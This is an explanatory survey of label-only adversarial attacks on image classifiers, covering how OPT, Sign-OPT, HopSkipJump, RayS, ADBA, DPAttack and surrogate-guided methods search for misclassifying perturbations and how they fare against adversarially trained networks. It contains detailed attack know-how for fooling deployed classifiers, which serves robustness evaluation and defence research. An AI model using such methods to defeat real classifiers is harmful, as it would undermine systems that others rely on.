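# Decision-based attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers: whether newer attacks keep their lead, and how to compare them fairly

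## Label-only attacks, adversarial training and two meanings of "advantage"

A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label or label-only attack, is a way to make an image classifier give a wrong answer when the attacker can see only the label it ranks highest. The attacker submits an image, reads the label, changes the image a little and submits it again. Researchers have published many of these attacks since 2017, with the largest reported gains on ordinary networks. Networks hardened by adversarial training, a defence that builds attacks into the training process, are harder to fool, and the gains on them are much smaller.

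The altered images are adversarial examples, inputs that look unchanged to a person but receive a different label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition network that may correctly label a picture of a tiger cat, then label it a bus after a slight change to its pixel values.

### How large a change counts as small

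CIFAR-10, the standard small test set in this field, consists of photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Write δ for the list of changes that an attacker makes to them. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

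The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value, and the l2 norm is its Euclidean length. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest size a test allows.

On CIFAR-10 the usual l-infinity radius is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A colour value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in an image can change at once. The usual l2 radius is 0.5 on the same scale. An attacker could use all of that on one colour value, changing it by half its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072, changing each by only about 2.3 levels out of 255.

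ImageNet, the standard large test set, has a thousand classes and roughly 150,000 numbers per image. The customary l-infinity radius for it is 4/255, but papers on attacks often allow more. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.05 for its main ImageNet comparison, which is 12.75/255, more than three times the customary value. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, object to such large radii and to the habit of testing on small, undefended networks. A larger radius can only make an attack easier, so a success rate means little without the radius used.

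### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel value. A score-based attacker does not have the parameters but receives the model's confidence in every class. If the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.91 to 0.90, the last change helped, even though the label stayed the same. A decision-based attacker receives only the label. An attacker without the parameters can also use a transfer attack, building adversarial examples on their own surrogate model in the hope that they fool the target too. Some decision-based attacks take directions from a surrogate and then refine them with queries.

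A query is one submitted image. For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, each query to a label-only model yields one bit, which is whether the label changed. A thousand queries yield at most a thousand bits, but specifying whether each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image should go up or down takes 3,072. A decision-based attack therefore cannot recover the full gradient sign with a thousand queries unless it assumes some structure in it. But an attack does not need every sign to succeed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the correct signs for the top 20 to 30% of gradients are enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

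One quantity turns these single bits into something that an attacker can minimise. Let F(x) be the label that the model gives to image x, let y be the correct label, and let d be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of ups and downs across the pixel values. The boundary distance along d is

$$g(d)=\min\{\,r>0 : F(x+r\,d)\neq y\,\},$$

the shortest step in that direction that changes the label. If d consists only of +1s and −1s, then r is the l-infinity size of the change; if d has Euclidean length 1, r is its l2 size. The attack succeeds as soon as it reaches a direction with g(d) ≤ ε.

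Measuring g takes a binary search. The attacker finds one step size that changes the label and one that does not, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten queries narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001, a quarter of one grey level. At that price a budget of 1,000 queries pays for about a hundred careful measurements, and much of the ingenuity in later attacks goes into comparing directions without measuring each one in full. (Strictly, binary search locates a crossing of the boundary, and if the label changes back and forth along the line it may not be the nearest one.)

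The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was, by their account, the first decision-based attack that scaled to deep networks and natural images. It starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original photograph. At every step it draws a random direction, moves sideways at a constant distance from the original, and then takes a small step inwards. If the model classifies the new image correctly, the algorithm discards the step. The step sizes adapt so that about half of the sideways moves stay misclassified. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network the median squared l2 change per value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, against 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepFool, both of which use gradients. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 DeepFool did better than the Boundary Attack, at 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ against 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. So one bit per query was enough to come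 close to gradient attacks in the size of the change. However, Liu and colleagues describe the walk as blind and extremely inefficient in queries, and the methods they compare were all designed to fix this.

### Adversarial training and the networks it produces

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its average loss, a number that is high when the network gives little weight to the correct label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby image instead:

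$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each training image, the change within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters so that the changed image gets the right label. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that each raise the loss and returns to the allowed radius whenever a step leaves it. The idea of training on adversarial examples goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, and Madry and colleagues gave it this min-max form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018).

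In terms of boundary distance, a model is robust at an image if g(d) exceeds ε for every unit direction d. Adversarial training uses gradients to choose where to push the boundary away from the training images. Relying on one kind of attack in this way may be a weakness. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that training on examples from a specific attack can lead to overfitting to that type of attack, so a different type may do better.

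Most of the robust models in this literature are WideResNets. A residual network, or ResNet, adds each block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. A WideResNet has fewer layers than the deepest ResNets but many more channels in each layer. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and ten times the basic width. Size helps under adversarial training because the network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each image. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists a set of CIFAR-10 models from a single 2021 paper, all trained with a million extra synthetic images. The small PreActResNet-18 classifies 56.66% of test images correctly under attack, WideResNet-28-10 60.73% and WideResNet-70-16 64.20%. WideResNet-106-16 improves on that by less than half a percentage point.

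The top 21 entries in that ranking all include a WideResNet or a variant of one. Trained weights were free to download, which made these models an obvious target for new attacks, and researchers still use them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests on WideResNet-34-10 at 8/255. The choice is harder to defend on ImageNet, where transformers and newer convolutional designs have overtaken WideResNet-50-2 by about twenty points. When an attack paper reports ImageNet results on "a robust WideResNet", the model is usually moderately robust by current standards.

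### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the current figures

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every allowed change. Djilani and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can only lower.

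The usual strong attack is AutoAttack, an ensemble with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two versions of PGD that tune their own step sizes, one aimed at specific wrong classes; FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary; and Square Attack, which changes square patches and uses scores instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. None is decision-based. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

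*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, illustrates the procedure with a small run in its documentation. A robust WideResNet-28-10 labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. A plain PGD attack leaves 58% robust accuracy. AutoAttack's first PGD variant breaks 19 of the 46, and the second breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 images, or 52%. The model's official robust accuracy, from the full evaluation, is 59.53%, so these 50 images were harder than average.

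The table below gives clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and the best known robust accuracy from RobustBench as of spring 2026. The last column, calculated from these two, is the share of correctly labeled images that the strongest known attack can flip. This share is an estimate of the white-box ceiling, the most that any attack could achieve at the given radius.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | White-box ceiling |
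|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255** | | | |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Madry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| Highest-ranked model, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| **ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255** | | | |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.0% | 100% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2020) | 68.46% | 38.14% | 44.3% |
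| WideResNet-50-2 (2024) | 68.76% | 40.60% | 41.0% |
| Highest-ranked model, Swin-L (a transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), which is not on this list, reports a higher accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

The ceiling limits how much two attacks can differ. On the best CIFAR-10 model, two attacks at 8/255 can hardly differ by more than about 21 points, whereas on a standard model they could in principle differ by 100. The gaps should therefore shrink somewhat on robust models, regardless of the quality of the attacks.

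### Success rates and query counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images for which the attack finds a label-changing image within both the radius and the query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image. Liu and colleagues compute it over 200 images, so each image changes the ASR by half a percentage point. Their formula counts every final image that the model labels incorrectly. Taken literally, this includes images the model got wrong before the attack began, unless the experimenters removed them first. Djilani and colleagues instead compare the final label with the model's original label. For the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model, the ceiling is 21.3% of the correctly labelled images, but it is 26.3% of all images if the initial mistakes count as successes.

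Papers usually report the mean and median number of queries next to the ASR. Liu and colleagues calculate the mean and median over successful attacks only, which can be very misleading. In their test on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 1,000 queries, one variant of an attack named Bounce has a median of 8 queries, against 97 for an attack named ADBA. But Bounce's ASR is 22.0%, while ADBA's is 93.5%. Bounce's median is low because it solved a few easy images almost at once and failed on most of the rest, and the median leaves out the failures. Its mean is higher than ADBA's, at 184 queries against 163, because a few slow successes raise it. Query counts are a fair comparison only when the two attacks succeed on much the same images.

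### Two claims under one word

Someone who writes that a decision-based attack has an advantage on robust models may mean that it beats older decision-based attacks. The relevant number is the lead, which is one attack's ASR minus the other's on the same model, at the same radius and query budget. The lead depends heavily on the budget. Liu and colleagues report that their own attack, DPAttack, leads ADBA by 32.5 points on the standard ResNet-50 at 50 queries. At 1,000 queries the lead is 4 points, and at 5,000 both attacks succeed on every image. On adversarially trained WideResNets at 1,000 queries, DPAttack's lead over ADBA is between 1 and 5.5 points, depending on the dataset and the DPAttack variant.

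The other claim is that adversarial training weakens decision-based attacks less than white-box ones. Brendel and colleagues raised the possibility in 2017, when they wrote that decision-based attacks might hold up much better against standard defences, including robust training. The reasoning is sound for defences that only hide or scramble the gradient. These stop gradient attacks but leave the decision boundary where it was, so an attacker who never uses gradients loses nothing. For example, a network with an unusual activation function in the RobustBench ranking scored 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but dropped to 7.40% after one more PGD run and thirty restarts of Square Attack. Adversarial training is meant to move the boundary itself, which puts it further away for every attacker, whether or not they use gradients.

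*RobustBlack* provides some evidence against the idea that label-only attacks are exempt from the effects of adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues found that ImageNet models that resist AutoAttack also resist attacks without access to the parameters. For example, LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained model from 2020. But LGV is a transfer attack, and its success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, so this drop is little evidence about attacks that query the target directly.

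Whether decision-based attacks lose more than white-box attacks can depend on how the loss is measured. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a decision-based attack, so the best white-box result can never be worse than the best decision-based one, and the claim has to be about how far success rates fall. The strongest white-box attacks fall from 100% on a standard model to about 44% on the 2020 WideResNet-50-2, a loss of 56 percentage points. A hypothetical decision-based attack that fell from 60% to 24% would lose only 36 points, but it would keep 40% of its original success rate, compared with about 44% for the white-box attacks. It would therefore lose less than they do in points but more in proportion. Neither measure shows whether a newer decision-based attack beats an older one, because the newest could still be the best even if all of them lost exactly as much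 as white-box attacks do.

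## How the compared attacks search for an adversarial image

Every attack in these comparisons looks for a direction with a short boundary distance, but the attacks differ in how they search. Some use hundreds of queries to estimate which way the boundary slopes. Others try whole patterns of +1 and −1 and keep those that shorten the distance. A few rely heavily on a surrogate model to guide the search.

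### Estimating the slope of the boundary

The idea of minimising the boundary distance comes from an attack called OPT. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, pointed out that the boundary distance g usually changes only a little when the direction changes a little. It therefore has a gradient, which an attacker can estimate by trial. OPT adds a small random vector u to the current direction θ, measures the boundary distance again, and computes

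$$\hat{g}=\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u,\qquad \beta=0.005.$$

If the nudge increased the distance, this estimate points along u, and OPT moves the other way. The estimate from a single random vector is very noisy, so OPT averages the estimates from 20 vectors and then tries several step sizes before it moves.

Most of the queries go to measuring g. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies any measurement error by 200, so each binary search has to be precise. On CIFAR-10, OPT needed about 77,000 queries per image to reduce the average l2 change to 0.163, while the Boundary Attack needed about 124,000 to reach 0.158.

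*Sign-OPT* (2019) does away with most of the binary searches. One query is enough to find out whether a nudge lengthened or shortened the boundary distance. The attacker goes the old distance in the new direction and reads the label:

$$s(u)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } F\!\left(x+g(\theta)\,\dfrac{\theta+\sigma u}{\|\theta+\sigma u\|}\right)=y,\\[2mm] -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \hat{g}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}s(u_q)\,u_q .$$

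Here σ is the size of the nudge. A correct label means the boundary is now further away, and a wrong one means it is nearer. The average of the Q signed vectors replaces OPT's estimate, and the attack steps in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues give 200 as the typical value of Q. A budget of 1,000 queries then allows at most four steps, because the attack also needs queries to find a starting direction and to measure g again after every step.

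How good is an estimate built from 200 yes-or-no answers? Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, derived this for a version of Sign-OPT with mutually perpendicular random directions. Let γ be the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient, so that 1 is a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. With q random directions and n values in the image,

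$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2]=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right).$$

With 200 directions, γ is about 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.03 on an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values. The ImageNet step is almost at right angles to the best one, so it points only slightly downhill.

Ma and colleagues write that the sign trick significantly reduces the accuracy of the estimate, but their own formula suggests a modest loss for random directions. Exact measurements along the same 200 directions would raise γ on CIFAR-10 from 0.20 to about 0.26 and take at least ten times as many queries. If the attacker instead used the 200 queries for 20 exact measurements of ten queries each, γ would be about 0.08. Signs therefore give a better estimate for the same number of queries, and the main limit on accuracy is the number of dimensions.

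HopSkipJump, introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), collects similar one-query answers around a point on the boundary. According to *Back in Black* (2021), the attack adds random noise to the image until the label changes, then uses a binary search back towards the original to find a point on the boundary. It submits many slightly altered copies of the image at that point and averages the alterations, adding those that give a wrong label and subtracting those that give the correct one. This average estimates the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The attack then steps along the normal into the wrong-label region and searches back towards the original again, which should lead to a boundary point closer to the original.

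*PopSkipJump* (2021) lists the settings. The binary search stops when its interval is n^(−3/2) times the distance to the original, which takes about 18 queries on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet. The number of altered copies grows with the square root of the round number, so round 16 uses four times as many as round 1. The step, as a fraction of the remaining distance, is inversely proportional to the square root of the round number.

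Liu and colleagues place two newer attacks, BounceAttack and TtBA, in this line. BounceAttack also samples the normal, and they run it from either a random or a targeted starting point. TtBA blends the current direction with the estimated normal, following what they call a "two-third" update rule, and uses the curvature of the boundary to detect when the search has settled in a poor local optimum.

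All five attacks depend for their efficiency on a boundary that is smooth and nearly flat at the scale of the nudges, so that the 200 answers all reflect the same slope. If the boundary is wrinkled at that scale, the answers reflect the wrinkles instead, and their average may not give a useful direction. The convergence proof of Cheng and colleagues assumes that the gradient of g changes gradually. Under that assumption, the search is guaranteed to find a direction where the gradient is close to zero after a number of steps proportional to n, but this may not be the direction with the shortest boundary distance.

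OPT and Sign-OPT were designed as l2 attacks. HopSkipJump's abstract describes versions optimised for l2 and for l-infinity, but Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, classify it as an l2 attack with an unoptimised l-infinity extension. They were presenting a competing attack, but the settings listed in *PopSkipJump* fit their classification, since all the distances are Euclidean. BounceAttack and TtBA use normal vectors, which are also a Euclidean concept, so l2 is their natural norm, although Liu and colleagues also run both under l-infinity.

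### Searching among patterns of plus and minus

If the decision boundary is flat, an attacker under an l-infinity limit has no reason to change any pixel value by less than the full radius, and only has to choose whether to raise or lower each one. Chen and Gu cite earlier findings that PGD, which can stop anywhere in the allowed region, also mostly ends at the region's corners, where every value has changed by the full radius. Their attack, RayS, therefore considers only directions in {−1, +1}ⁿ.

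That still leaves 2^3072 patterns for a CIFAR-10 image, far too many to search by guessing. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on how many random patterns guarantee an even chance that one has a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient. If the unknown constant in the bound is set to 1, the bound is about 1.5 × 10¹³. A normal approximation gives a figure nearer 50 million, but both figures exceed any query budget.

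RayS starts with a direction whose values are all +1, which brightens the whole image. It flips the signs in one half of the values, then in the other half, then in each quarter, each eighth and so on. It checks each flipped pattern once, at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the label is still correct there, RayS drops the new direction, which cannot be better provided that the label changes only once along the line. If the label is wrong, RayS keeps the flip and runs a binary search for the new, shorter distance. Sign-OPT makes a similar check but averages the results of 200 checks, whereas RayS acts on each result immediately. RayS also has no step size or nudge size to tune.

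Chen and Gu prove that, with unlimited queries, single-value flipping ends at a pattern that no further single flip can improve. Real query budgets run out well before that. Even if every flip took only one query, 1,000 queries would just about cover the division into 512 blocks. Each block would then still hold six values on CIFAR-10 and nearly 300 on ImageNet.

### A four-value example

Suppose that an image has only four values, that a linear boundary separates the labels, and that the model answers correctly as long as

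$$5\delta_1-\delta_2-3\delta_3+\delta_4<0.24 .$$

For a sign pattern d, let the score be 5d₁ − d₂ − 3d₃ + d₄. The distance to the boundary is 0.24 divided by the score. If the score is negative, the label never changes in that direction. The best pattern is (+, −, −, +), with a score of 10 and a distance of 0.024. The allowed radius is the usual 0.031, and binary searches run to a precision of 0.001. RayS then proceeds as follows.

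| Pattern | Score | Boundary distance | What RayS does | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | 2 | 0.12 | measures the start | 10 |
| (−, −, +, +) | −6 | none | drops the flip after the fast check | 1 |
| (+, +, −, −) | 6 | 0.04 | keeps the flip and measures it | 8 |
| (−, +, −, −) | −4 | none | drops the flip after the fast check | 1 |
| (+, −, −, −) | 8 | 0.03 | keeps the flip, measures it and stops | 7 |

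RayS succeeds after 27 queries with three of the four signs right. It spends only two of those queries on flips that it drops. It spends nearly all the others on binary searches, including precise measurements of 0.12 and 0.04 that are soon out of date.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) removes this waste by finding which of two directions is better without measuring the boundary distance of either. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then tests both at the same distance. If neither changes the label, ADBA keeps the old direction. If only one does, ADBA keeps that one. If both do, it halves the distance and tests them again, increasing the distance if both then fail, until only one changes the label.

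In the example, ADBA starts at a distance of 1 and first compares the patterns (−, −, +, +) and (+, +, −, −). Only the second changes the label, so ADBA keeps it after two queries. The next comparison takes two more queries and selects (+, −, −, −). Flipping the third value of this pattern gives a score of 2, and flipping the fourth gives 10. Both flipped patterns change the label at distances of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, but at 0.0625 only the one with the fourth value flipped does. ADBA therefore has all four signs right after 14 queries. Its recorded distance is 0.0625, twice the allowed radius, but the true distance is 0.024. One more query at the radius would show that the attack has already succeeded. The published algorithm doesn't make this query and relies on later comparisons to reduce the recorded distance.

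The average number of queries per comparison can be estimated by treating the two candidates as independent. Let p be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within the tested distance. Testing both candidates at that distance separates them with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest, at one half, when the distance is the median of the possible boundary distances. An attacker who always tests at the median therefore needs two rounds on average, or four queries. The ADBA-md variant estimates this median instead of halving the interval. It used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on six standard ImageNet networks, while plain ADBA used 4.3 to 4.8.

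Wang and colleagues compare these four queries with about ten for a binary search in RayS and conclude that RayS needs about 2.5 times as many queries as ADBA. This overstates ADBA's advantage, because RayS runs a binary search only on flips that pass the fast check, and a rejected flip uses one query in either attack. In their own totals, ADBA's average query count was 60 to 70% of RayS's, not the 40% that their estimate implies. Unlike RayS, ADBA can also replace a good direction with a worse one, because the winner of a comparison only has to change the label at the recorded distance, which may be well beyond the true boundary distance of the direction it replaces. Wang and colleagues tested an extra comparison with the old direction and found that it doubled the queries for little improvement.

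The example also shows why the norm an attack was designed for matters. The shortest l2 path to this boundary follows the weights, (5, −1, −3, 1), and is 0.04 long. It changes the first value by 0.033, which is just outside the l-infinity radius. The sign pattern (+, −, −, +) crosses the boundary at 0.024 in l-infinity, but its l2 length is 0.048. Each direction is therefore the shorter of the two only in its own norm. The l-infinity gap between them is larger in high dimensions. If the 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 image followed a bell curve, the best l2 direction would need about three times the l-infinity radius of the best sign pattern.

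A mismatch of norms does not always matter. In Chen and Gu's l-infinity tests on standard models, with 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 99.7% of CIFAR-10 images and RayS on 99.8%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% and RayS on 99.8%. The networks and radii also differed, but HopSkipJump's drop suggests that the larger number of input dimensions hurts it at least as much as the norm does.

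### When neighbouring values disagree

RayS and ADBA save queries by flipping large blocks, which works if the values in a block mostly need the same sign. Chen and Gu took this assumption from work on score-based attacks, which had found that the gradients of neighbouring pixels are correlated. When the values in a block need different signs, flipping the whole block helps less. In the example, flipping the second half corrected the third value but made the fourth wrong, so the fourth needs a separate flip.

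Liu and colleagues found that gradient signs change often among the values that matter most, the 2% with the largest gradients. Runs of equal signs there averaged about one value in convolutional networks and about two in transformers. In response, they designed DPAttack, which keeps ADBA's method of comparing pairs but changes the starting pattern and the blocks.

DPAttack builds its starting pattern from the image itself, without using any queries. It cuts the image into small squares, for example eight pixels wide, and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each square as a sum of coarse and fine waves. It measures how much the strength of each wave varies from square to square, draws random noise with the same variances, turns the noise back into pixels, and keeps only their signs. In most photographs the coarse waves vary more than the fine ones, so the result has patches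 of pixels with the same sign. On a standard ResNet-50, the average boundary distance of this start was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start and 0.518 for RayS's. DPAttack therefore has much less distance to remove to reach the allowed radius of 0.05.

This start is good only if the model is most sensitive to the waves that vary most in the clean image, and the evidence for that is mixed. On ResNet-50, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was above 0.9 in both colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness. On a robust WideResNet-50, it was 0.70 in brightness and negative in both colour channels. To reduce the risk of a bad start, DPAttack also builds a pattern from randomly coloured squares and begins with whichever of the two has the shorter boundary distance. One variant uses squares of a fixed size, while the other chooses the size for each image, which takes about 15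 queries on a standard model and 25 on a robust one.

DPAttack divides the starting pattern into runs, which are stretches of consecutive values with the same sign. It flips groups of whole runs, whereas RayS and ADBA would split them. On ImageNet, this reduces 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs, depending on the size of the squares in the starting pattern. When one flip in a pair succeeds and the other fails, DPAttack stores the successful flip. The next time this happens, it compares the new successful flip with the stored one before accepting either.

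In a test on a standard vision transformer with 500 queries, the frequency-based start raised the success rate only when combined with blocks that follow its runs. With ADBA's blocks, which break up the pattern, it reached 75.5%, the same as the all-ones start, so its shorter starting distance gained nothing. With blocks that follow the runs, it reached 85.5%, while the all-ones start, which has no runs to follow, stayed at 75.5%.

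Liu and colleagues' theoretical explanation for this is less convincing. They count how many runs each same-sign block of the true gradient touches, find an average close to one, and conclude that the runs fit the gradient well. But most of these gradient blocks are a single value long, and a single value lies in exactly one run however the runs are drawn. Their measurements of the search direction, whose similarity to the true gradient sign rose faster with run-following blocks than with ADBA's, are better evidence.

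RayS, ADBA and DPAttack are all designed for the l-infinity norm. According to Ma and colleagues, RayS supports only untargeted l-infinity attacks. Liu and colleagues also report l2 results for DPAttack, though it still searches over sign patterns.

### Taking directions from a surrogate model

Two networks trained on similar data often have similar gradients. An attacker can compute the gradient on their own surrogate model, without querying the target, and use it as a first guess at the target's gradient. Prior-OPT, by Ma and colleagues, adds this guess to Sign-OPT.

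The boundary distance comes from a binary search, so the attacker cannot differentiate it directly, even on their own model. Ma and colleagues use the surrogate's margin instead, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Let h(θ, λ) be the margin at distance λ in direction θ. On the surrogate's boundary the two scores are equal and h is zero. Differentiating h(θ, g(θ)) = 0 gives

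$$\nabla g(\theta)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta h}{\partial h/\partial\lambda},$$

so the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance is proportional to the gradient of its margin, which is easy to compute.

The remaining problem is how far to trust it. A simpler variant, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the surrogate's direction like any random one and gives it a weight of +1 or −1. This wastes a good guess. If the surrogate's gradient were perfect, the similarity of the combined estimate to the truth would be only 0.07, because 199 random directions with equal weight would drown it. Prior-OPT first merges the random directions into a single vector v, with one query for each, as in Sign-OPT. It then measures the slope of g along the surrogate's direction p and along v:

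$$v^*=\frac{g(\theta+\sigma p)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p+\frac{g(\theta+\sigma v)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v .$$

Estimating these slopes requires binary searches, but with one surrogate there are only two slopes, and they set the weights automatically. A useless p has a slope near zero, so it gets almost no weight. Each additional surrogate adds one more term.

By Ma and colleagues' formulas, the surrogate's gradient on a CIFAR-10 image needs a cosine of only about 0.014 with the true gradient to be more useful than another random direction. If the cosine is 0.3, the combined estimate with 200 directions reaches a cosine of about 0.36, compared with 0.20 for Sign-OPT. Random directions alone would need about 600 queries per step to reach 0.36. The surrogate can also supply the starting direction. Prior-OPT either gets this direction by running PGD on the surrogate or picks the best of 100 random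 ones.

This family depends on the surrogate and target having similar gradients, and Liu and colleagues warn that performance falls sharply when their architectures differ, for example between a convolutional network and a transformer. The results of Ma and colleagues on a standard vision transformer partly support this. With a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, Prior-OPT reduced the mean l2 change at 1,000 queries to 42.8, compared with 51.1 for Sign-OPT, but at 10,000 queries it was slightly behind, at 5.2 against 4.6. The mismatched surrogate may have stopped helping because the extra binary searches eventually used more queries than they saved. Adding ConViT, a transformer-like surrogate, lowered Prior-OPT's figures to 26.5 and 3.6. For attacks on adversarially trained targets, Ma and colleagues chose surrogates that were also adversarially trained.

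ARS-OPT improves on Sign-OPT without any surrogate. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, took the idea from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which uses momentum. The attack maintains the current direction θ and a second vector m that accumulates past steps. It estimates the gradient at a point between the two,

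$$\tilde\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\,m,$$

which anticipates where the search is heading. The same signed answers then update both vectors. The update of m uses a rescaled estimate that is correct on average, as the convergence proof requires. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients to this scheme, in much the same way as Prior-OPT adds them to Sign-OPT.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, the gap to the best boundary distance shrinks like 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex. Convexity would rule out poor local optima, but g need not be convex for a deep network. The rate also matters little if the query budget allows only a few steps. In their untargeted tests on standard ImageNet models, the benefit of momentum depended on the model attacked. Against a Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT reduced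 the mean l2 change at 10,000 queries to 7.2, from 9.9 with Sign-OPT. Against Inception-v4, it did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, with a mean change of 9.3 compared with 8.8.

A smaller search space made more difference on Inception-v4. Xu and colleagues also ran ARS-OPT with random vectors from a space of 9,408 dimensions, the size of a 56-by-56 image, instead of the full 268,203. This cut the mean change at 2,000 queries from 46.6 to 25.0. PARS-OPT with one surrogate did worse in the smaller space, with a mean change of 19.6 compared with 14.0 in the full space, so a restriction that helps random vectors can make a good surrogate gradient less effective. All these results use the l2 norm, for which Xu and colleagues designed both attacks. Prior-OPT accepts either norm, but its main ImageNet comparisons also use l2.

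## The view that newer attacks keep their lead on robust models

According to Liu and colleagues, DPAttack beats earlier attacks on adversarially trained networks as well as on standard ones. They concede that the gains on robust models are "numerically modest" but consider them a significant improvement because these models are so hard to attack. Most of the evidence for this view comes from their comparison of six attacks, two of them in two variants, on two robust networks.

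### DPAttack on robust WideResNets

Liu and colleagues ran each attack on 200 images, with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. Their ImageNet target is a WideResNet-50 trained at a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), and they attacked it at 0.05, well beyond its training radius. They describe the CIFAR-10 target only as an adversarially trained WideResNet from RobustBench. Their results table gives no attack radius for it, but their standard CIFAR-10 tests use 0.05. The table below compares these success rates with those on standard networks at the same budget.

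| Attack | Robust CIFAR-10 | Standard CIFAR-10 | Robust ImageNet | Standard ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 4.5% | 49.5% | 10.5% | 20.5% |
| BounceAttack (2024), random start | 3.5% | 53.0% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| BounceAttack (2024), targeted start | 3.5% | 36.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| TtBA (2025) | 1.5% | 77.5% | 3.5% | 32.5% |
| RayS (2020) | 20.5% | 93.5% | 44.5% | 89.5% |
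| ADBA (2025) | 20.0% | 97.0% | 45.0% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack (2026), fixed squares | 22.5% | 98.0% | 50.5% | 95.5% |
| DPAttack (2026), squares chosen per image | 21.0% | 97.0% | 48.5% | 97.5% |

DPAttack with fixed squares ranks first on both robust networks. It leads the best older attack by 5.5 points on ImageNet (11 of 200 images) and by 2 points on CIFAR-10 (four images).

The gap between the two families of attack is much larger, and it is the best evidence that a lead can survive adversarial training. On the robust ImageNet model, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack, which search among patterns of plus and minus signs, all succeed on at least 44.5% of images, while no attack that estimates the slope of the boundary exceeds 11%. On CIFAR-10, the worst sign-pattern attack leads the best slope-based one by 16 points on the standard network and by 15.5 on the robust one.

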